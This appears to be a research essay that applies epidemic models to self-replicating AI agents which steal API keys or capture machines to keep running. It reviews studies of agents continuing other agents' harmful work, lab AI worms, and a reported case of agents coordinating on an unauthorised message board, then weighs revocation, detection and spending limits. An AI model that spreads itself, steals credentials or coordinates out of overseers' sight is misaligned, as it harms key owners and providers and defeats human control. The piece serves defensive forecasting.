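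The spread also relied on an outside service that the attacker had to keep running. Defenders could have weakened every infection at once by blocking that service, much as an AI provider could cut off many stolen keys together. In a version without the service, tested on another model, infected assistants left the infection out of 32 per cent of new files at the first step in the chain and about 65 per cent at the second.

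### Mutation, contagion and recovery

The previous studies all started with a deliberate attack. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent ask whether harmful behaviour that arises by accident could spread in the same way. In their account, a "mutation" occurs when an agent starts to misbehave during ordinary work. Contagion occurs when other agents see what it is doing and continue it, and recovery occurs when an agent stops or someone isolates it.

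If each decision has a small chance p of starting such behaviour, the chance of at least one start in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in 10,000, for example, the chance after 10,000 decisions is 63 per cent. Making p ten times smaller lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, but does not slow an outbreak that has already begun.

Whether an outbreak grows depends on R0 = dq, where d is the average number of times an infected agent passes its work to another before recovering, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the harmful behaviour. When agents run on different models, the next-generation matrix gives the average number of agents of each type that an infected agent of a given type infects. R0 is then the largest eigenvalue of this matrix and plays the same role as λ1 in the network models for worms.

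Wu and colleagues measured how often agents take a harmful action when they take over harmful work in progress. They wrote 20 scenarios and ran each once per model and condition. In the main test, which used four models, agents took the harmful action in 0 to 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. When they received a record of another agent's harmful work and an instruction to continue, they took it in 40 to 95 per cent of cases. That share was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly.

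These shares suggest that an agent that rarely starts harmful behaviour may still readily continue it. If the shares were values of q, an infected agent would have to pass its work to between 1.05 and 2.5 others for R0 to reach 1. But the researchers warn against estimating R0 from a single handover, since an agent that carries out a harmful action does not necessarily pass it on. They also used a modified model to write the harmful records, so records of real failures might have a different effect.

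The low rate on ordinary tasks is also uncertain. An agent that did nothing harmful in 20 tasks could plausibly still do something harmful in as many as 14 per cent of tasks, so the rate is far too imprecise for estimating how often outbreaks would start.

The tests don't measure recovery, because an agent that took no harmful action had not necessarily corrected itself. In a further 60 runs, one model received only part of the harmful record and never carried out the action. It never completed the task safely either, as 22 runs timed out and the other 38 ended without a result. Counting these runs as recoveries would produce a removal rate based on agents that had only stalled.

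Wu and colleagues also tested whether supposedly separate agents could communicate. They passed information between two isolated environments in a widely used testing setup, but they supplied the address themselves and used no AI model. They showed that a path existed and, separately, that agents would continue harmful work, but they did not observe an agent finding such a path or starting a chain of infections.

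Wu and colleagues describe a real case of coordination, in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood investigated and counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. The agents may have recruited one another, but they may also have received the same information or found the board independently. Only recruitment would be contagion, and here too the number of participants can't show whether it happened.

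### Measured and assumed inputs

The table shows where each study's main inputs came from.

| Study | Success per contact | Number of contacts | Removal | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Measured in simulations, chosen for the theoretical curves | Fixed by the chat rules | Set by memory size, chosen for the curves | Chat round |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Measured | Fixed by the researchers | Not modelled | Session |
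| Zhang and colleagues | Measured, 40–84% | Assumed, mainly five per cycle | Assumed, 5% or 50% per cycle | Cycle of unknown length |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Measured, 69–100% | Recorded, but from a scripted schedule | No cleaning | Scheduled step |
| Wu and colleagues | Harmful actions measured, onward spread not | Not measured | Not measured | None |

Success per contact is the easiest input to measure because researchers can repeat the same encounter hundreds of times in a laboratory. The number of contacts and the removal rate depend on how people use and supervise their agents, so researchers would have to observe real deployments to measure them. None of these studies includes such observations over time, and none gives a transmission or removal rate per hour or day.

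## Which parameters decide whether the loop passes the threshold?

R is the rate at which an infection causes new ones, multiplied by the mean time it lasts. In a loop that runs on stolen keys, an infection is a key that an agent is using. The rate depends on how often the agent attacks, how often it succeeds and how many usable keys each success brings in:

R = attempts per day × success per attempt × new usable keys per success × mean days a key lasts

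Halving any of the four factors halves R, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one defence to another. Defences differ in which factor they change and how far they can change it.

### What sets the rate of new infections

The number of attempts per day depends on how much inference a key allows, so rate limits lower R even when nobody suspects a theft. Stephen and Babar report that Google's customers can track their Gemini usage against limits on requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day.

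Laboratories have measured success per attempt more often than any other factor. Guan and colleagues' worm took full control in 44 per cent of its attempts and copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled, so about 39 per cent of attempts would produce a new copy. But every machine in that network had a planted weakness. A forecast for a real network has to multiply that 39 per cent by the share of machines the agent can exploit, which patching reduces.

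R depends on the number of credentials per machine, not the total number. An agent that breaks into a machine can use only the keys it finds there or can reach from there. If the number of machines and the number of keys both doubled, R would stay the same, although an outbreak could grow twice as large. The 1.28 million AI secrets that GitGuardian found in public in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to R. The share of code repositories that contain a secret is more relevant. GitGuardian found at least one in 32.2 per cent of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones, but this counts secrets of every kind, and most of them wouldn't pay for a model.

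Limiting what a stolen credential can do also lowers the rate. In July 2026, npm made a change that stops a thief from using one stolen token to create others. This reduces the number of new credentials per theft, even if the stolen token lasts just as long. The change covers only one type of token, and GitHub notes that its own personal access tokens are unaffected.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical agent uses each stolen key to get one new key every two days, and each key works for four days on average. Then R is 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

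Suppose owners cause all of these removals, at a constant rate of a quarter of the keys per day. If the provider then starts to detect abuse and independently cuts off keys at the same rate, the total rate is half the keys per day. The average key then lasts two days instead of four, and R falls to 1.

Removal rates add, so the faster cause of removal has the most effect on how long a key lasts. If owners take 30 days on average to remove a key and the provider takes one, a key lasts 0.97 days on average. If owners acted twice as fast, this would only fall to 0.94 days.

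This calculation assumes that the provider eventually finds every stolen key. If it never notices one key in ten, those keys last the full 30 days, and the mean lifetime rises from 0.97 days to almost four. With a new key every two days, R would be 1.9 instead of 0.5. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of abuse a provider misses as well as how fast it catches the rest.

Surveys of revocation times tend to leave out the slow cases in a similar way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* reports that 24 per cent of organisations take more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after it may have been exposed. That result is consistent with both a loop that dies out and one that grows, depending on how long the slow group takes. If the other 76 per cent take half a day and the slow group takes two days, the mean is 0.9 days and R in the example is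 0.4, so the loop dies out. If the slow group takes 30 days, the mean is 7.6 days and R is 3.8, so the loop grows.

### No revocation time is safe in itself

If stolen keys last four days on average and each leads to a new one every two days, R is 2. With the same key lifetime, R would be 0.5 if each new key took eight days and 48 if it took two hours. A company therefore can't judge whether it revokes keys fast enough without knowing how fast an agent would use them to get new ones. Containment deadlines for past worms varied similarly, from seconds to months.

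Some infections do most of their spreading early or late, and then the mean lifetime isn't enough to calculate R. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* uses a more general formula. For each age τ of an infection, let β(τ) be the rate at which it would cause new ones if nobody intervened, and let F(τ) be the chance that nobody has removed it by then. Adding up over all ages gives

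R = ∫ β(τ)F(τ) dτ

With two independent causes of removal, F is the product of the chances of escaping each. The formula means that R equals R0 (here, the value of R without any removal) multiplied by the chance that a key still works after one generation interval. That interval is drawn from the intervals that would occur without removal.

Suppose each stolen key, unless revoked, leads to the theft of two more exactly two days later. Revoking every key after one day brings R to zero, while revoking them after three days leaves it at 2. Postman's stolen npm token was closer to the second case, since the worm had stopped using it three hours before the company revoked it.

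Defenders also benefit if an infection becomes visible before it spreads. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests this may explain why the 2003 SARS outbreak was far easier to control than COVID-19, which people could pass on before they had symptoms. An agent must query the model before it can steal its next key, so the provider has some evidence of the attack in time to act. The key's owner may see nothing until the bill arrives, which could be after the next theft.

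### Why the shape of the delay matters

In the worked example, a second cause of removal halves the life of a key only because both causes act at constant, independent rates. The table shows what happens if the provider instead cuts off every stolen key that is still working on its fourth day. Without the cutoff, keys in all three cases last four days on average and each lead to a new key every two days, so R is 2.

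| How long keys last without the cut-off | R with the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Exactly four days each | 2 |
| Four days on average, with a constant removal rate | 1.3 |
| One day for nine keys in ten, 31 days for the tenth | 0.65 |

The cut-off has no effect in the first case, because owners have already revoked every key by then. In the last case, it brings R well below 1 by ending the few infections that last a month. A cut-off after half a day would bring R to about 0.25 in all three cases.

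*Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases* (Wearing, Rohani and Keeling, 2005) found the same effect for isolating patients. Models with a constant recovery rate include a few people who stay infectious for a very long time. Isolation greatly shortens these infections, so the models underestimate how much control is needed. Most real infections last closer to the average, which makes early detection more important.

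For leaked keys, a constant-rate model could instead underestimate the benefit of a control that catches old keys, such as an expiry date, because GitGuardian's survival figures have such a long tail. But those figures cover leaked secrets in general, not the keys that thieves are using.

The shape of the delay also affects any attempt to estimate R from the growth of an outbreak. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that different formulas in use for this estimate differ only in the distribution of generation intervals they assume. With growth rate r and mean generation interval T, the SIR model gives

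R = 1 + rT

If all generation intervals are equally long, the result is

R = e^(rT)

This second value is the highest that R can be for a given r and T. When the intervals vary, early infections speed up growth more than late ones slow it, so the outbreak needs a lower R to grow at the same rate.

The number of working keys in the example initially grows at a rate r of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per day, and the mean generation interval T is four days, so rT = 1. The SIR formula correctly gives R = 2, so defenders would have to cut R by half to stop the loop. A forecaster who assumed that every generation interval was four days would get R = 2.7 from the same data and conclude that a 63 per cent cut was needed.

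Wallinga and Lipsitch combined the growth rate of the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities, 0.20 per day, with a mean generation interval of 2.85 days from Japanese households. R was 1.57 with the SIR formula, 1.73 with the observed distribution of intervals, and at most 1.77 for any distribution with that mean. An outbreak that neither grows nor shrinks has R = 1 whatever the distribution, so we can tell from case counts which side of the threshold an outbreak is on, even when we can't tell how far it is from the threshold.

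Ignoring a waiting period between theft and use causes a larger error. Suppose the number of infections grows at the same 0.25 per day, but each stolen key lies unused for four days on average before its four days of activity. R is then (1 + 0.25 × 4) × (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 4, twice the estimate that ignores the wait. Such waits do occur. After Permiso leaked a key, about 40 days passed before intruders used it heavily.

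In an extreme example, Wearing and colleagues fitted two models, one with a waiting period and one without, to the same influenza outbreak at an English boarding school with 763 pupils. The two curves looked much alike, but R0 was 35.9 with the waiting period and 3.74 without it. The researchers attribute part of this gap to the small population.

### How a spending limit changes R

A spending limit caps how much inference a stolen key can pay for, so the number of new keys per stolen key is at most the limit divided by the average inference cost of capturing one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is $100 a month and capturing a new key costs $200 on average. Each stolen key can then lead to at most half a new key per month on average.

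The limit resets every month, so it caps the rate, but R still depends on how long the key lasts. In the example, R stays below 1 as long as owners revoke stolen keys in less than two months on average. Without the limit, they might have only days.

A spending limit protects less as inference gets cheaper. If prices halved and the agent needed as many tokens as before, the same $100 would fund twice as many attacks. Nobody has measured how much an agent spends to capture a key in the field, so an owner can't calculate which limit would keep R below 1.

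Some spending controls send alerts without limiting spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a hard limit, which makes further requests fail, from a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue. Spending can slightly exceed even the hard limit because it doesn't take effect instantly.

Owners can also switch off the protection by accident. When a spending limit on Google's cloud pauses a service, the owner can lift the limit by hand to restart the service. According to Google Cloud, the limit then won't trigger again that month unless the owner raises the amount. If an owner restarts a live product this way without first replacing the stolen key, the agent would be able to spend without limit until the end of the month. Google sends alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the limit, so an attentive owner has two warnings before the service stops.

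### When one decision ends many infections

Adding removal rates together assumes that infections end independently, but a provider that recognises a pattern of abuse may cut off most of the keys involved at once. Averaging these mass cutoffs into an ordinary removal rate can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the loop passes the threshold.

Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, study this kind of removal mathematically. In their model, individuals multiply at rate b and die at rate d. Disasters strike at random times, κ per unit of time on average, and each individual survives a disaster with probability p. The population is certain to die out if

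b − d ≤ κ × ln(1/p)

Using an averaged removal rate would put κ(1 − p) on the right instead, which is always smaller. The average number of individuals can therefore grow without limit even though extinction is certain. A few runs go a long time without a disaster, and their populations become large enough to pull up the average while most runs shrink.

The table applies their formulas to the worked example, using the rates from before the provider begins its constant removals (b = 0.5 and d = 0.25 per day) and a sweep every ten days on average. The second column gives the R a forecaster would calculate by averaging the sweeps into the removal rate. The last column gives the time it takes, in the long run, for the loop's chance of survival to halve.

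| Keys ended per sweep | R from averaged removal | Outcome | Chance of survival halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.47 | May survive | – |
| 95% | 1.45 | Certain to die out | 16 months |
| 99% | 1.43 | Certain to die out | 8 weeks |
| 100% | 1.43 | Certain to die out | 7 days |

The averaged R is above 1 in every row and barely changes between them. The outcome depends on the share of keys that survives each sweep. The number of keys grows about twelvefold in the ten days between sweeps, so the loop recovers fully from a sweep that leaves a tenth of them but not from one that leaves a twentieth. Sweeps that end 90 per cent of keys still help a great deal, because they cut the chance of survival for a loop starting from one key from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

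Even when the loop is certain to die out, it can take years to do so, as in the second row. Raising the share of keys ended from 95 to 99 per cent helps a defender far more than one might expect from an increase of four percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how well real sweeps would work, because the model treats surviving keys as a random selection, as vulnerable to the next sweep as any others. In practice, the stolen keys that survive may have something in common, such as belonging to another provider. If a tenth of the loop's keys come from a second company that takes no action, the first company can never revoke more than 90 per cent of the keys, and every sweep will miss the same ones.

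New credentials can also replace revoked ones, as they did after npm's mass revocations. When npm ended its classic tokens, GitHub explained in its announcement how to create replacements, including the type that npm had to revoke five months later.

### When the agent doesn't need a key

Revocation, provider detection and spending limits work only if somebody can cut off the agent's inference. Guan and colleagues argue that even perfect controls of this kind would not stop their worm, because it runs an open-weight model on the machines it captures.

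Their argument is correct for the worm they built, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists defences in reply that still act on the other factors of R. Patching lowers the success rate per attempt, cleaning or isolating a host shortens the infection, and segmentation limits how many machines a copy can reach. For example, if defenders divided the 33-host laboratory network into three closed parts of 11, an outbreak could reach at most 11 hosts, however high its R.

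Guan and colleagues recommend several of these measures. Their worm left recognisable traces, including regular connections on unusual ports and the same passwords used on many hosts. They deliberately included nothing to hide it, so defenders may find a hostile worm harder to detect and slower to remove.

A loop might use both stolen keys and captured hardware, in which case the two routes have to be assessed together. *Compositional Threat Analysis* works through an invented example with two classes of infected agent. An active agent of the first class infects, on average, 0.75 others of its own class and 0.40 of the second. An active agent of the second class infects 0.45 of its own and 0.55 of the first. Each class would die out by itself, but because the classes also infect each other, R for the whole system is 1.09. In the example, stronger isolation and faster removal lower all four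 numbers and bring R down to 0.38.

If the first class stands for stolen keys and the second for captured hosts, then with the same numbers, revoking keys twice as fast halves the number of new compromises each key causes and lowers R from 1.09 to 0.75. Revoking keys instantly leaves only hosts infecting hosts, with an R of 0.45, the lowest value revocation can achieve. Key-based controls could slow the outbreak but not end it if R for hosts alone were above 1, as Guan and colleagues fear, but they may determine whether the combined loop grows if it stays below 1.

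### Which quantities are best known?

The table ranks the quantities from best to worst known. The order of the middle rows is debatable because the good data for each row cover something slightly different from the quantity needed to calculate R.

| Quantity | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Providers publish the rules and some of the amounts | How many customers use them, and the inference cost of each new key |
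| Success per attempt | Laboratory rates, such as 44% for Guan and colleagues' worm | Rates on defended networks |
| Supply of usable credentials | GitGuardian's counts of public leaks | Working AI keys within reach of a typical compromised machine |
| Key lifetime | GitGuardian's survival figures for leaked secrets | Lifetime of AI keys once a thief is using them |
| Generation interval | At most about 1.4 days per step for the longest chains in the laboratory worm | Any measurement outside a laboratory |
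| Provider detection | General descriptions of methods | Time to cut-off, and the share of abuse that providers miss |

Good data on the upper rows can't make up for poor data on the lower ones, because the factors multiply. If three of them were each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, R could be 27 times higher or lower than the best estimate.

Provider detection is the least known of the six parameters, yet it could make several of the others unimportant. If a provider caught nearly all stolen keys within an hour, it would hardly matter whether owners took a day or a month to revoke them. If providers miss a large share, the mean lifetime of a stolen key depends on the owners' slowest responses, which surveys and decoy keys measure worst.

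## Can a model fitted to past worms forecast such a loop?

The equations used to model past worms apply fairly well to a self-financing loop, but the rates researchers fitted to those worms do not. Without rates measured for such a loop, a model can show how the parts of an outbreak depend on one another, but not how large the outbreak will become.

### The case for transfer

Epidemic equations contain only counts and rates, so they don't depend on how each infection happens. If each infection causes new ones at a steady rate, early growth equals the transmission rate minus the removal rate for agents running on stolen API keys, just as it does for influenza or the Code Red worm.

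Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect that a small model copying itself among cheap household devices would have "a doubling time of days". This figure is a projection, and it is for a model that runs on hijacked devices instead of stolen keys, but it allows a first calculation. With a doubling time of three days, ten infections would become about 10,000 in a month.

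The epidemic threshold also applies to these agents, however they steal their keys. Defenders can try to bring the spread below it without predicting how large the outbreak would otherwise become.

A loop may be more complicated than a classic worm, because owners leak new keys after revoking old ones and defenders speed up or slow down. Botnet models already include such complications. The model fitted to Conficker allows reinfection and a removal rate that changes over the years, and Dagon and colleagues' model includes machines that people switch off at night. These models can also handle a slow agent. The same infection term described both Slammer and Conficker, even though Conficker's fitted transmission rate was more than a million times lower.

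### Why the fitted rates don't carry over

That millionfold range is also the problem with using a past worm's rate, since a forecaster has no basis for choosing which worm. Code Red's rate depended largely on how fast it sent probes. An agent, by contrast, may work on one target for hours or days, at a pace that depends on its model, hardware and keys.

Guan and colleagues point out that a traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit has been enough to interrupt its spread. An agent can try another attack when one fails. A patched machine was immune to Code Red, but it may just be a harder target for an agent, so the "removed" group in the SIR model no longer has a clear meaning. The agent's abilities also affect which hosts are susceptible. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of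 hardware.

Nobody knows how many accounts and servers such an agent could exploit, and the number is hard to estimate even for an ordinary worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites an estimate that 400 million computers in active use ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could attack if they lacked the patch. The worm infected about 230,000, or one in 1,700. Patches and the early shutdown explain much of the gap, but a forecaster who had used 400 million as the susceptible population would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. For agents, the population is also growing. Gizmodo quotes the laboratory worm's creators as saying that the computing available to such worms increases as more consumer devices can run language models.

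Slow spread also makes forecasting harder, because people have time to change the rates. Slammer reached almost every vulnerable machine before anyone could respond. An outbreak of agents might last for weeks, during which owners would revoke keys and attackers would rewrite their tools. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers in 2021, owners patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days of the patch's release, according to Halstead and Righetti. A worm that needed those flaws and doubled every five days would have doubled only twice in that time. An agent that could switch to another weakness would lose fewer targets, but a forecaster would not know how many fewer.

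Over longer periods, reactions to worms have changed how often major ones appear. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, 13 of which appeared between 1999 and 2004. At that pace, about 40 more would have followed by 2023, but the list has only four. Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline to better security, some of it introduced in response to the worms. After Microsoft changed Windows XP's default patching settings in 2004, for example, the share of up-to-date users rose from 5 to 90 per cent.

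### Early data fit very different peaks

Even if a forecaster waits for the first real outbreak and fits the model to it, several sets of rates may fit the same counts, as with Conficker. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and research on human epidemics shows that it can be serious.

In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population of 10 million. The transmission rate was 0.21 per day and the removal rate 0.07, so the true R0 was 3. They added random noise to the daily counts of new infections, fitted the SIR model to the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. The fitted R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until more than half the population had been infected. By the SIR formulas, 13 per cent of people would be infected at the peak if R0 were 1.88, and 48 per cent if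 it were 5.01. The true figure was 30 per cent.

As with the invented worms earlier, very different rates can produce the same early growth. All three pairs of rates in the table give growth of 0.14 per day, or a doubling time of five days. The last column shows the cut in transmission needed to bring R down to 1.

| Transmission rate per day | Removal rate per day | R0 | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
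| 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.21 | 0.07 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.175 | 0.035 | 5 | 80% |

The three curves don't separate clearly until susceptible people become scarce, and by then a forecast of the peak has lost most of its value.

More careful statistics would not remove the problem. Melikechi and colleagues considered a forecaster who has watched the same epidemic for 60 days, half the time to its peak, and detects every infection, but with 20 per cent noise in the counts. They took the best possible test that rejects the true parameter values 5 per cent of the time, and calculated which wrong values it would fail to reject half the time. By their formula, these include R0 values of 2.2 and 6.7.

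In real outbreaks, it is also unclear how many infections go unrecorded. Melikechi and colleagues fitted the model to New York City's first two weeks of COVID-19 cases, up to 14 March 2020. They estimated an R0 of 1.03 if the city had recorded 1 per cent of infections, and 3.58 if it had recorded 25 per cent. Without any change in behaviour, about 6 per cent of the population would eventually catch the disease at the lower R0 and 97 per cent at the higher. Yet all nine reporting rates they tried gave a doubling time of between 1.0 and 1.2 days.

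Stolen keys would pose the same problem, since decoys and providers detect an unknown share of them. If that share stays constant, the doubling time estimated from the counts is still right. But if a provider introduces a better detector during the outbreak, its counts will rise faster than the number of stolen keys. New York had a similar problem because it was expanding its testing during those two weeks.

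One remedy is to measure how long infections last instead of inferring it from the curve. Melikechi and colleagues note that the growth rate is easy to estimate, so a forecaster who also knows the removal rate can calculate R0. For a human disease, medical knowledge rules out many values. For example, New York's lowest R0 implied that people were infectious for only 76 minutes, far too short for COVID-19.

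A spending limit could stop a thief from using a stolen key within 76 minutes, while a key that nobody checks might work for months, so general knowledge rules out few values for the removal rate. Providers' records could supply the rate, but they would have to come from the outbreak itself, because the rate depends on how owners and providers behave. The length of a human infection, by contrast, depends largely on the pathogen.

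### When growth slows but does not stop

The response to an outbreak makes its future harder to predict, even when the early fit is good. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) added lockdown to the SIR model and fitted it to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those cases well, but it gave a 26 per cent chance that the measures would make the epidemic peak and a 74 per cent chance that they would only slow it.

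Cases in fact peaked around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and a forecast fitted before a policy change is hard to test afterwards. Even without that change, the April peak would not show that the forecast was wrong, because an outcome with a 26 per cent chance is hardly surprising.

Castro and colleagues also warn against treating a bend in the curve as evidence of control. They generated data from their model using typical values from the Spanish fit. Cases at first double every 1.7 days. Lockdown gradually lengthens the doubling time to about 31 days, but the epidemic keeps growing. Even with these error-free data, a forecaster who fitted the model only to the growth phase would get widely diverging forecasts.

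A loop could behave the same way after a first wave of revocations. The number of working stolen keys might level off for weeks, then start growing again from the accounts of owners who had not responded. Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can confidently give only the probabilities of different outcomes, not the date of the peak.

### GovAI's risk model and survey

An epidemic model starts from an existing infection, so it can't predict whether or when somebody will release the first agent. Halstead and Righetti approach that kind of question by asking people for probabilities.

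Their study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. It excludes worms that build botnets and worms that change their own code after release, so an adaptive agent falls outside its scope. Their results are therefore useful here for testing the method, but not for estimating the risk from a loop.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a data-damaging worm is the need for an "elite exploit", an attack on software used by more than 10 million systems that requires no action by the victim and gives the attacker a high level of control from a distance. They ask how much the risk would grow if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit with three months of full-time work. They assume by default that the AI is an open-weight model without safeguards.

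The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the probability that the class could launch a worm within a year by the probability that at least one member would do so if able. The result, p, is that class's chance of attacking. The chance that at least one class attacks is

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)

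Multiplying P by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage for the year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one class has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, another has a 20 per cent chance and the rest have none. Then P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $2.8 billion.

The formula assumes that the classes act independently, but a war could make several of them more willing to attack at once. It also stops at the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti say a first attack might lead to better security or inspire copycats, but they leave out both effects because these are difficult to model. So although their method doesn't fit a curve, it has the same difficulty as an epidemic model in accounting for how people react to an attack.

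Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with high scores in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including four experts. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another. In such small groups, one person's answer can noticeably shift the median.

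The table gives the first wave's median answers about 2026. The two chances without further AI progress are calculated from the increases the study reports.

| Question | Group | Without further AI progress | If AI makes elite exploits easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
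| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups agree more closely on the effect of AI than on the level of risk. The experts' estimate of 41 per cent is almost three times the superforecasters' 15 per cent, but both groups thought AI would roughly triple the chance.

The damage estimates also depend heavily on the question. Halstead and Righetti calculated expected damage from the chances each group gave for a world without further AI progress, and got $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters. When they asked about total damage directly, the experts' answer was six times higher and the superforecasters' was ten times higher. The direct question also included smaller attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage. They call the higher figures for a world without further AI progress implausible,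 since worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year since 2009.

The risk model gives a more modest result, implying that easier exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The top of each of its 90 per cent ranges for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

The forecasts of timing became outdated fastest. The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2032 and the median superforecaster in 2030, although the study's summary gives 2031 and 2029. Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, less than a year after the first answers. Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

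Halstead and Righetti write that the timing forecasts "now appear conservative". They don't think AI had reached the hypothetical level when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight version of such a model would reach it.

### Scenarios and laboratory measurements

A scenario describes one possible outbreak and its consequences without estimating how likely it is. Halstead and Righetti used scenarios to limit the range of possible damage. They first scaled up the costs of WannaCry and NotPetya to the number of machines that worse versions could have reached. Two of their three calculations gave hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's gave lower totals. In these, malware infects 2 to 4 per cent of the world's two billion computers and costs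 about $2,600 per infected computer.

Halstead and Righetti took $150 billion from the Lloyd's scenarios as a rough upper limit and $10 billion as a lower limit, though their calculations with the survey answers start at $1 billion. The malware in the Lloyd's scenarios arrives in phishing emails, whereas WannaCry needed no action by its victims and might have reached more machines. Scenarios therefore also have the problem of using one kind of attack to describe another.

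Scenarios for a self-financing loop could assume that stolen keys last an hour, a day or a month. Comparing them would show defenders which assumptions lead to growth, without requiring an estimate of how long keys last on average. However, readers may treat the worst case as a prediction.

Laboratory measurements can replace some assumptions before any outbreak. They provide success rates and generation intervals for a particular agent, but on a network the researchers designed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports experts' doubts about scale. Moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, so a worm that carries its own model might spread more slowly there than in a laboratory.

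An agent that runs on stolen keys does not need captured hardware to run its model, because the model stays on the provider's computers. It might therefore spread faster than the laboratory worms, but the provider can cut off its access. Spread rates from experiments with captured hardware could be too high or too low for a loop that uses stolen keys.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it can forecast | Main weakness for a loop |
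|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model | Counts over time and the length of infections | Current direction, doubling time, effect of faster removal | No recorded outbreak to fit |
| Risk model and survey (Halstead and Righetti) | Judgments about attackers and damage | Chance of an attack in a given year | Answers vary with the group and the question |
| Record of past attacks | A fairly stable rate of attacks | Average number of attacks per year | No past loops to count |
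| Scenarios | Assumptions about reach and cost | A range of possible damage | No probabilities |
| Laboratory measurement | A working agent and a test network | Success rate and speed of that agent | No real defenders or providers |

### What a model could forecast

Once researchers had observed a loop spreading, they could estimate its doubling time from repeated infection counts. The estimate would be useful for only a short time, because errors compound. Suppose they estimated a doubling time of seven days, with an error of up to 20 per cent either way. After four weeks, the number of infections would have grown between 10-fold and 32-fold. After 12 weeks, the range would be 1,000-fold to 33,000-fold, even if the growth rate had stayed constant.

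The forecast would be even less reliable if growth were roughly linear, as it was for the laboratory worm, because each doubling would take longer than the last.

Researchers could also use counts to tell whether the number of working stolen keys was rising or falling, as long as they saw about the same share of the keys each time.

A model could compare the effects of different defences before any outbreak, but it could not show whether they would be enough to stop a loop. Revoking credentials fast enough to halve R would stop a loop with an R of 1.9 but not one with an R of 5, and early counts might fit both values.

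No epidemic model could forecast the onset, because that depends on what people build and choose to release. Models cannot yet forecast the final size either. In the SIR model, an outbreak with an R0 of 2 infects about 80 per cent of susceptible hosts, but that could mean 800 accounts or 800,000, depending on how many are susceptible. Even a forecaster who knew that number would have to assume that nobody changed their behaviour during the outbreak.
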